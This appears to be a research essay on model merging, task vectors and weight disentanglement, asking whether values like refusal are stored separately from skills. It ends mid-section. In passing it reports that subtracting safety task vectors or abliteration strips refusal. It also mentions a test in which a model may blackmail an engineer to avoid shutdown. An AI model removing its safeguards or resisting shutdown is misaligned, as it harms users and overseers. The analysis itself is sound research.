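# Sign conflicts and parameter interference as evidence about how values are stored in neural networks

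## Fine-tuning, weight differences and model merging

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Engineers use it to combine skills. For example, averaging a model trained on mathematics with one trained on code often produces a model that can do both. But sometimes the merged model does badly at a task that one of the original models did well. Researchers have looked for the cause in the weights, for instance in those that one model's training raised and the other's lowered. When one model has learned a skill and the other a value, such as refusing to help with harm, these conflicts seem to be evidence about where a network stores values and whether it stores them separately from skills.

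### Weights and the stages of training

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers, called weights, then applies a simple function and passes the result on. A large language model has billions of weights. Together with the input, they determine everything the model does, but nobody can tell what a single weight is for by looking at it.

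Training sets a model's weights through many small adjustments. At each step, the training program measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss), works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in that direction. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a much smaller set of data chosen for a purpose.

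In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce answers like the examples in its training data. Other methods train on judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation.

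Developers use all of these methods for both values and capabilities. A value here means a trained disposition about what to do, such as refusing harm, being honest or not flattering the user. A capability means what a model can do when it tries. This distinction is about behaviour, and ordinary training doesn't make it. Training adjusts one shared set of weights to lower one loss, and no step reserves some weights for values and others for capabilities, so any separation between the two would be a by-product.

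### The task vector

Full fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number or arrangement, so the pretrained weights can be subtracted from the fine-tuned ones. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named this difference a task vector. For pretrained weights θ₀ and fine-tuned weights θ₁, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and an edited model has the weights θ₀ + λτ. The factor λ sets the strength of the edit, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it using held-out data.

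Suppose a model has only four weights, and two teams fine-tune separate copies, one on mathematics and one on refusing harmful requests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After mathematics training | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| After refusal training | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
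| Mathematics task vector | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Refusal task vector | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Base plus both vectors, λ = 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Base plus both vectors, λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The last row is also the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. Weight 1 has a sign conflict because mathematics training raised it and refusal training lowered it, so the changes partly cancel. Both runs moved weight 3 in the same direction, and at λ = 1 the merged model's change is twice as large as either run's. Weights 2 and 4 each changed in only one run.

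Cosine similarity is a common summary of how two task vectors relate. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Here the products sum to −0.01 and the lengths are about 0.245 and 0.173, so the cosine is about −0.24. Because the cosine combines all the weights into one number, it doesn't show that the agreement on weight 3 offsets half of the conflict on weight 1.

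Ilharco and colleagues computed these cosines for versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found that most task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. The largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as those that involve reading digits. Unrelated changes should produce a cosine near zero even if they affect the same weights. Two random vectors with a billion entries, for example, typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 and disagree in sign on about half their entries. A cosine near zero is therefore not good evidence that two tasks occupy separate parts of the network.

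*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), partly explains why adding such differences can give sensible results. It shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient. The gradient of two combined losses is the sum of their separate gradients, so if each team took a single training step from the same base model, adding the two task vectors would give exactly the same step as training on both tasks together. With longer training the match becomes less exact, because the two runs compute their later gradients at different weights.

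### Why the models need a common start

Averaging two models' weights position by position makes sense only if each position has the same function in both. For example, a layer might have two hidden units (intermediate values that the layer computes), the first responding only to input A, with weights (1, 0), and the second only to input B, with weights (0, 1). A second network with the same units in the opposite order behaves identically if its next layer's weights are reordered to match. Averaging the two networks gives both units the weights (0.5, 0.5), so the merged network can't distinguish A from B.

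The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the number of such equivalent arrangements as (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because pretraining gives each unit its role before the copies diverge, and fine-tuning mostly preserves those roles.

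Even networks that start from the same weights may not combine well. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random weights, varying only the order and random alteration of the training images. They then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For every network but the smallest, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. This rise in error disappeared when they trained one network for a while before splitting it into two copies. The shared training had to last for about 3% of the run for a small classifier, ResNet-20, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Two models with no such rise in error between them are said to have linear mode connectivity.

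Pretraining does the same on a larger scale. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On one set of photographs the distance was 193, against 815 for the pair trained from scratch, although on chest X-rays the difference was far smaller (200 against 255).

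Distance matters because it appears in a bound that Song and Zheng give for averaging two fully trained models. The averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (L/8) × distance², where L here is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. If L is the same, the bound calculated from the photograph figures is about 18 times larger for the models trained from scratch.

Some exceptions do exist:

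- Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the hidden units of one network to match another and could then merge some independently trained image classifiers without any barrier.
- Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the idea to language models, whose design allows more kinds of function-preserving rearrangement, by training a rearrangement for each of the two models. Barriers fell to nearly zero at 160 million weights and were small for models with billions.
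- Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, merged small image networks trained on entirely different data, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Earlier work had needed very wide networks, with 8,192 units per hidden layer, to blend independently trained models without any reordering.

Ito and colleagues looked for an ordering in which each network's weights give roughly zero when applied to the other network's internal activity, rather than one that makes the two networks similar. Both computations can then run side by side in one set of weights. They point out that this is a different property from having weight vectors at right angles. Whether two sets of weights disturb each other depends on the signals that pass through them, which a position-by-position comparison of weights leaves out.

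For everyday merging of language models, *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining weights as a simple first option when the models share an architecture, an initialisation and a tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into pieces).

### The methods and how well they work

Five methods recur in the literature. The first four merge models, and the fifth is a fine-tuning method whose results people often merge.

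- Simple averaging takes the mean of each weight across the models.
- Task arithmetic adds the scaled task vectors to the base model, or subtracts one to weaken a behaviour.
- TIES discards the small entries of each task vector, picks one sign for every weight, and averages only the entries that have that sign.
- DARE deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss.
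- LoRA freezes the base model and trains a small addition to its weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices.

There are many models available to merge. Cai and colleagues count more than two million on the sharing site Hugging Face as of June 2026. Developers of large models also use merging. Song and Zheng cite Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model whose makers merged weights to carry long-form reasoning over into a model that answers briefly. The makers of DeepSeek-V4 instead trained separate experts for separate domains and then trained a single model to match their outputs. Cai and colleagues class this as fusion of behaviour rather than arithmetic on weights.

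The more elaborate merging methods have not clearly beaten the simple ones. Cai and colleagues reproduce a comparison that merged five specialised versions of Llama-3.1-8B, in which task arithmetic averaged 48.7% accuracy, TIES 46.8% and DARE 45.2%. Song and Zheng describe a larger test of six methods on four language models, in which only task arithmetic reliably improved on the starting models. TIES was designed to resolve sign conflicts, so if those conflicts were the main problem in merging, one would expect it to outperform simpler methods more often.

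Cai and colleagues found no general theory that reliably predicts whether a merge will succeed, so people build the merged model and test it. There are partial predictors. *Will it Merge?* (2026) links success to how well the base model already handled the fine-tuning data. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged models fine-tuned on eight language tasks and found that the choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of method. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9% to between 17% and 44% under all five methods. Measures of conflict between the weights, including sign disagreement, barely correlated with these collapses, while differences between the models' internal representations correlated strongly.

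### The question about values

If a model's values were stored in separate weights, a developer could freeze those weights while teaching the model new skills, copy them into another model built from the same base, or check whether anyone had changed them. An attacker could also delete them without damaging the model's capabilities. If values and capabilities share weights, editing one disturbs the other, and any further training risks changing the values.

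Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the task vector of safety training can turn a safety-trained model back into an unaligned one, which suggests that safety values may be stored separately. But they also warn that removing gender bias may damage a model's answers to factual questions about gender, as might happen if the bias and the facts were stored together.

Subtracting a task vector at full strength from the model it came from provides weak evidence about how values are stored, because the result is the base model by definition, however tangled the weights are. The informative experiments are those in which the model has also changed in some other way. For example, researchers might add a refusal vector to a model that has since learned mathematics, or subtract it from one, and then test both behaviours. Merging provides many such experiments, which is the main reason it seems relevant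 to how values are stored. Each merge changes the weights by a known amount, and researchers can measure the resulting behaviour. They have to measure each behaviour separately, because a good average score can hide the loss of a single capability, as Cai and colleagues note, and could also hide the loss of a value.

Drawing a conclusion about storage from such an experiment requires two further inferences, and either can fail. The first is from weights to behaviour. Sign conflicts are a property of the weights, and the results of Cao and colleagues suggest that they are a poor guide to interference, the loss of one trained behaviour when another weight change is added. The second is from what changed to where the behaviour is stored. A task vector records what fine-tuning altered, which may be rather little if pretraining has already built most of what a behaviour needs. For example, a model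 pretrained on millions of descriptions of harm and of people declining to take part in it may need only a small weight change to start refusing. The task vector would then contain that change, but most of what refusal depends on would be in the base model's weights, and subtracting one fine-tuned model from another would not reveal it.

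## What "stored separately" can mean

Researchers use "stored separately" in at least five senses, and it is easy to find evidence for one of them and then draw a conclusion that needs another. Suppose one fine-tuning run teaches a model mathematics, and a second run from the same base teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The two behaviours could be separate in any of these ways:

- Disjoint weights: no weight changes in both runs.
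- Orthogonal directions: the two task vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. They may still change the same weights.
- Distinct subspaces: a weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and a change to the matrix often has most of its effect along a few directions (particular combinations of those numbers). The main directions of the two changes are at right angles.
- Functional separation: each change affects the model's output only on its own task's inputs. This is weight disentanglement.
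- Removability: an engineer can take one behaviour out and leave the other in place.

Researchers looking for safety regions usually aim to find disjoint weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that score each weight or neuron by how much it matters for safe answers and keep the highest scorers. Researchers can then do the same with ordinary requests and subtract the second set from the first. The remaining weights are disjoint from the second set by construction, so the lack of overlap is not evidence about the model. Researchers need to test whether the remaining weights still control safety. Li and colleagues therefore require that changing a safety region should change the model's safety behaviour without affecting its other abilities, and that different safety datasets should lead to the same region.

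*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares subspaces using the ten strongest directions of each change, matrix by matrix. One of its measures is the average squared cosine between the two sets of directions, which is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space.

Functional separation depends on inputs as well as weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) measured it in CLIP by adding a second task vector and counting how often the model's predictions on the first task's inputs changed. The paper's definition requires tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. Values don't fit this requirement well because their inputs do overlap. A request to write a computer virus is an input for both coding and safety, and honesty matters for almost every answer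 a model gives. The definition doesn't cover such inputs, where both weight changes ought to have an effect.

Removability comes in degrees. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted task vectors from a small version of CLIP, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, and accuracy on a control task fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. They had required in advance that the control task keep at least 95% of its performance. Any such test requires a choice about how much damage still counts as leaving the other behaviour in place.

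### Three cases with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to distinguish these senses. Its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the input. Both weights start at zero, so any nonzero output comes from fine-tuning. The table gives three pairs of weight changes, each with one change for task A and one for task B, along with one test input per task.

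| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for task A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Change for task B | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Input for task A | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Input for task B | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output of each change alone on its own input | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum of the changes | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Output of the sum on A's and B's inputs | 2 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
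| Do the changes share a weight? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sign conflict? | Yes | No | No |
| Cosine between the changes | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In Case 1 the two runs move the second weight in opposite directions. The merged model still does both tasks perfectly, because A's change gives 1 − 1 = 0 on B's input and B's change gives 0 on A's input. The two inputs differ only in their second number, and the opposite signs on the second weight prevent the tasks from interfering with each other.

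Removing this conflict with TIES merging would lose one of the tasks. If TIES picks plus as the sign for the second weight, the merged change is (1, 1), which is A's change, and the output on B's input is 0 no matter how much the change is scaled. If it picks minus, the output on A's input is 0 instead.

In Case 2 the runs change different weights, so they can't conflict in sign. But B's change contributes 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1 on A's input, which cancels the 1 that A's training produced, so task A is lost while task B is unharmed.

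Training on the single input (1, −1) would normally move both weights, but case 2 can arise if task A has a second input, (1, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The only weights that fit are then (1, 0), which is the change in the table. After merging, the output is 0 for (1, −1) and 2 for (1, 1).

Case 3 has the same inputs as Case 2. The changes share a weight and are far from orthogonal, but the merge still works because each change gives 0 on the other's input.

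With only one output, each change acts along a single input direction, so orthogonal directions and distinct subspaces are the same thing. In larger matrices, two changes can be orthogonal and still have the same subspaces. For example, one run might change only the two diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix, both by the same amount, while the other run changes only the two off-diagonal entries in the same way. The changes share no weights, but each affects every input and output direction, so their subspaces are identical.

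A behaviour can be removable without being separate in any of the other senses. For example, a network might have one hidden unit that detects harm and feeds two outputs, one that refuses a request and one that labels it as harmful. Setting the single weight between the hidden unit and the refusal output to zero removes refusal and leaves the labelling intact. But both behaviours depend on the same hidden unit, so further training that altered it would affect both.

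Some implications do hold:

- Disjoint weights are always orthogonal, because every product in the sum that gives the cosine contains a zero.
- Changes in fully perpendicular subspaces are orthogonal too.
- If two changes are functionally separate, subtracting one removes whatever it added and leaves the other's effect alone. It may still not remove the behaviour, if the base model already had some of it.

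No property of the weight changes alone guarantees functional separation, and papers are most likely to skip the argument that connects the two. *ChainLoRA* (2026), a method for teaching a model several tasks in succession, adopts Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' idea that entangled updates let one task's training alter another's behaviour, then infers that making the updates' directions mutually orthogonal is enough to remove the entanglement. Case 2 is a counterexample if "entanglement" keeps its original meaning.

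Whether a weight change disturbs the output on an input depends on the angle between the change and that input's gradient, the direction in weight space along which the output rises fastest. In the two-weight model, this gradient is the input itself. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) derives functional separation from orthogonality, but it assumes that outputs respond linearly to weight changes, and it approximates the angle to the gradient by the angle between the two task vectors. Linearity holds exactly in Case 2, so the failure there comes from the approximation.

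Experiments on real models suggest the same thing. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for an image generator on 30 different objects and merged them in pairs, forcing the two adapters' contributions at each layer to be orthogonal. As a control, they randomly dropped parts of each contribution without enforcing orthogonality. Five people judged which pictures showed both objects better, and the orthogonal merges won only 52.7% of the comparisons with the control. Plain addition beat the orthogonal merges in 81.3% of comparisons, apparently because dropping parts of the contributions lowered image quality. In language models, *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging a refusal change with a nearly orthogonal harm-recognition change largely destroys the recognition.

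### From clashing weights to stored values

The argument from merging to the storage of values runs roughly as follows. A safety-trained model and a mathematics model have clashing weight changes, so safety and mathematics must share weights, and an engineer can't edit one without disturbing the other. If the changes don't clash, the two are separate, and the engineer can freeze or transplant the safety. Either version needs four premises:

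1. Clashes between weight changes mark shared storage.
2. A measure taken weight by weight reflects what the weights do.
3. The difference that fine-tuning makes shows where a value is stored, and not merely what switches it on.
4. Refusal and similar test behaviours stand for values in general.

Parts of the merging literature assume something close to the first two. Song and Zheng call sign conflicts perhaps the most pernicious form of interference, and they count a conflict only where both changes exceed some threshold. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) treats a high rate of sign conflict as evidence of destructive interference, and overlap among the most-changed weights as competition between tasks. But Case 1 has both a sign conflict and an overlap, and no interference.

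Even real interference would be hard to interpret as evidence about storage. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of task vectors to a 1.5-billion-weight model. They measured how far the merged model's predictions differed from those expected if each vector contributed its own separate effect, as a share of the total movement away from the base model. On code prompts, this share was about 2.5% for code combined with mathematics, about 8.5% for code combined with safety, and highest, at 9.3%, for two training runs on the same task. Those two runs had no competing aims, although adding them also doubles the size of the change, which could account for some of the discrepancy. A large discrepancy may therefore mean that two changes do similar things, which is some support for shared storage but not for the idea that the two behaviours conflict.

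When a merged model loses a behaviour, that also doesn't show that the information behind it is gone. Crisostomi cites earlier evidence that merging hides a task's information rather than destroying it.

The results of Zhu and colleagues cast serious doubt on whether weight-by-weight measures reflect function. When they tested on code prompts, combining code with safety produced 6.0 points more interaction than combining code with mathematics. When they tested the same weights on mathematics prompts, it produced 0.1 points more. A sign-conflict rate or a cosine gives one number per pair of models, so it can't be right for both kinds of prompt. The difference also fell from 6.9 points to 0.3 on a set of public code prompts when they put the prompts into the instruction format used in fine-tuning. They also found that summaries of the weights failed to predict how new pairs of tasks would interact.

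Zhou and colleagues report slightly more encouraging results. They merged 190 pairs of CLIP models with five methods and used 28 measures to predict the merged models' accuracy. Weighted combinations of the measures correlated with actual accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, so success is partly predictable. The most consistent signals came from gradients, which require running each model on sample data. The same measure could predict success under one merging method and failure under another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it detects a fact about storage. The tasks were all image classification, and none involved a value.

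The premise about switches is harder to test by merging, because merging uses only the changes made in fine-tuning, and these don't include what pretraining built. In the imaginary network, fine-tuning might change only the weight that connects the harm detector to refusal. Some evidence suggests that real models resemble this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that one model's grasp of morality formed in pretraining and its refusal mechanism mostly afterwards. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a model that refused more at each stage of training, while the answers it gave did not become less accurate.

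### Why refusal is a poor stand-in for values

Most experiments on where models store values measure refusal. Refusals are easy to count, and many researchers treat refusal as the goal of alignment, as *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) notes in a review of work on refusals. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes how researchers score AI agents, which is by whether they refused and complied when they should have. An agent can get a perfect score even if it used access to a whole account for a legitimate task that required only one folder.

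A disposition to refuse harmful requests is a value, but a refusal test records only that the model declined, and models also decline when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that both kinds of refusal share a dominant direction in the model's internal activity, with further features specific to each. So weights that researchers identify by comparing refusals with compliance may partly control refusal in general.

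Refusal can also change while related behaviour stays the same. When Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal from OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-weight model, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the scores for moral judgement with and without refusal were almost identical (0.73 and 0.75). However, judging that an act is wrong is closer to a capability than to a value, since a model may judge correctly and help anyway. The result also may not carry over to other models, because Llama, another of the four in the study, seemed to draw on much broader moral content when it refused.

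*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that removing refusal from two models, Gemma and Qwen, had side effects. Fafuła asked the original and altered versions of each model to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall over the coming week. The original models never refused this task, yet the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Removing refusal therefore also changed the models' optimism about shares, which is a disposition, though hardly a value.

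The two studies disagree about how much else changes in a model when refusal is removed. Measuring only refusal would not reveal this disagreement, because the altered models refuse less in both studies.

Other test behaviours have the same weakness. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behaviour on this test but did not improve results on separate audits. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma did about as well on the test with a small fraction of the data, and did better on a broader assessment. A task vector from the narrower training would probably contain mostly a habit specific to that kind of dilemma, and someone who located the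 weights behind it might wrongly conclude that they store the model's integrity.

A value may not have a location in a network at all. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a value priority is a ranking, which becomes visible only when two values compete. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and then concrete dilemmas. Compared with the questionnaire, benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the dilemmas for all ten models, and conformity and power ranked lower for nine. Each model's weights were the same in both tests, and only the questions differed. Training that changed how a model treats either security or independence could also reverse its ranking of the two, so there may be no set of weights that holds the ranking itself. Refusal tests cover one such ranking, harm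 avoidance against helpfulness, and mostly use a single blunt request.

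## Adding and subtracting weight changes

Ilharco and colleagues provided the first evidence that fine-tuning makes separable changes to a network in 2022. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and added the resulting weight changes, called task vectors, to the original model. Because some tasks are harder than others, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned for that task. This normalised accuracy averaged 98.9% for pairs of task vectors. With all eight, the best merged model reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight tasks together.

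The method also worked on six versions of the language model T5 that other people had fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news. When combined in pairs, these models kept 96.7% of their performance. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that addition causes so little interference because the task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

They also combined vectors by analogy. They trained three separate copies of CLIP to give the meaningless label "something" to pictures of queens, men and women, respectively, and computed queen + man − woman from the resulting vectors. The largest model then gave the label to every picture of a king, although it had not been trained on any king with that label. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell by only one point. CLIP had learned what kings look like in pretraining, so the vectors probably only linked that knowledge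 to a new label.

### Subtracting a behaviour

Subtracting a task vector from the base model is a more informative test than subtracting it from the fine-tuned model, which only restores the base model. It moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, to values training never reached, so the result is not guaranteed. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

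The experiment that came closest to testing a value concerned toxic language. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. They generated a thousand texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

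| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction did better on both measures than training on polite comments. Perplexity changed little partly because Ilharco and colleagues used the strongest edit that kept it within 0.5 of the original, so the main result is how far toxicity fell within that limit. Toxicity fell less in smaller models, from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector gave 3.2%, which is seven more toxic texts per thousand than subtraction gave, and that difference could easily be chance.

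The random vector is also a weak control, because it shows that the direction of the edit matters but not that the direction is specific to toxicity. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns to write like an online commenter, and moving away from that style might lower toxicity by itself. Subtracting a vector trained on polite comments would have tested this. Contrastive weight steering, a later method, deals with the problem by taking the difference between the weights of two models trained on opposite traits.

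Subtraction works less well on behaviour that a model already had before fine-tuning. Across the image tasks, it removed more accuracy where fine-tuning had added more. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning changes little, the vector gives no clear direction to reverse. This limits the method's use for studying values, because further training on a value that is already strong in a model may change the weights only slightly.

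### Weight disentanglement and its error

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked what has to be true of a network for this arithmetic to work. Their answer was weight disentanglement. For task vectors τ₁ to τ_T, added at strengths α₁ to α_T, it requires that

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) if x is an input for task t
- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

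where f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The property says nothing about quality, and a network could satisfy it and be bad at every task.

Real networks satisfy it only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁[f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)] + P₂[f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂)]

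f is the predicted label, and P₁ and P₂ are shares of the first and second tasks' inputs. If adding the second vector changes 10% of the predictions on the first task's inputs, and adding the first vector changes 5% of the predictions on the second task's inputs, the error is 0.15.

In the smallest CLIP model the error was low in a small region around the pretrained weights and grew once both strengths exceeded 1. Some of the agreement near the start is trivial, because at strengths close to zero every version of the model is nearly the base model. The rest of the pattern follows from expanding the output around θ₀:

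f(θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + α₁Jτ₁ + α₂Jτ₂ + ½α₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½α₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + α₁α₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The last term depends on both vectors at once, so neither fine-tuning run could have corrected for it. Halving both strengths halves the direct effects (the terms with J) but cuts this interaction to a quarter. Small edits therefore combine well, but interference grows as the edits get larger.

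The effect is large in practice. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) added eight ordinary task vectors to the same CLIP model at full strength. Average accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 48.4% for the model with no fine-tuning. At the best strength, the same vectors gave 73.5%.

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the network from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, which is about chance. Training from random weights probably also moves the weights further, which would worsen interactions between the weight changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the pretrained weights are arranged.

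### Training changes to be separable

If the interaction term causes the problem, linearised fine-tuning is one way to remove it. This method replaces the network with its linear approximation, f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀), for both training and use. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of merged models by up to 5.8 points. After subtraction, accuracy on the targeted task was up to 13.1 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on ImageNet was about the same.

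Linearisation roughly doubles the compute needed to train and run the model, according to Sommariva and colleagues, and it can make the model worse at individual tasks. Crisostomi adds that it can't be applied to models already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Linearity also doesn't guarantee disentanglement. The two-weight model in the previous section was exactly linear, and in Case 2 it still lost a task. What remains is the direct effect of one task's change on the other task's inputs. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, showed that for a linearised network this effect has an exact formula. Adding task B's vector at strength α changes the output on task A's inputs by an average squared amount of

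α² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B, where G_A is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over task A's inputs.

In the two-weight model, J(x) is the input itself, so at α = 1 the formula gives the square of the output that B's change produces on A's input. This is 0 in Cases 1 and 3 and 1 in Case 2, so the formula correctly singles out the one merge that fails, which neither sign conflicts nor cosines did.

Porrello and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty during training. The full matrix G_A is far too large to store, but they could approximate it well from 128 to 256 examples per task, and teams can share the approximation without sharing their data. Sommariva and colleagues then trained an ordinary network to imitate the internal activity of a linearised one, with a similar penalty calculated from general data. The finished model costs no more to run, though training takes three times as long. Their tests on the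 small CLIP model gave these accuracies:

| Fine-tuning method | All eight tasks, full strength | All eight tasks, best strength | Target task after subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 20.4% | 60.5% |
| Linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% | 9.3% | 60.5% |
| Linearised with penalty (Porrello and colleagues) | 86.0% | 86.1% | 2.8% | 61.5% |
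| Ordinary network imitating a linearised one | 88.3% | 88.3% | 9.6% | 62.1% |

Sommariva and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately and found that the penalty confining each weight change to its own inputs mattered more than linearity.

The base model and the eight tasks are the same in every row, but the weight changes interfere badly or hardly at all depending on the training method. Interference between two ordinary fine-tuned models is therefore partly a product of how they were trained, and doesn't show that the network has to store the two skills together.

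Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with separate inputs, such as cars and digits. Sommariva and colleagues ran one small test on preferences. They trained one copy of a 1-billion-weight Llama model to be helpful and another to be brief, then added the two vectors in varying proportions. Linearised training, and a method that imitates it, gave better compromises than ordinary training. But helpfulness and brevity both apply to every answer, so the definition of disentanglement doesn't cover them, and the test could only measure how good the compromise was.

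Ordinary safety training looks less separable than some skills, at least on some prompts. The extra interaction Zhu and colleagues found between code and safety remained when the vectors were the same size, and was 7.6 percentage points on general instruction prompts.

### When the property holds

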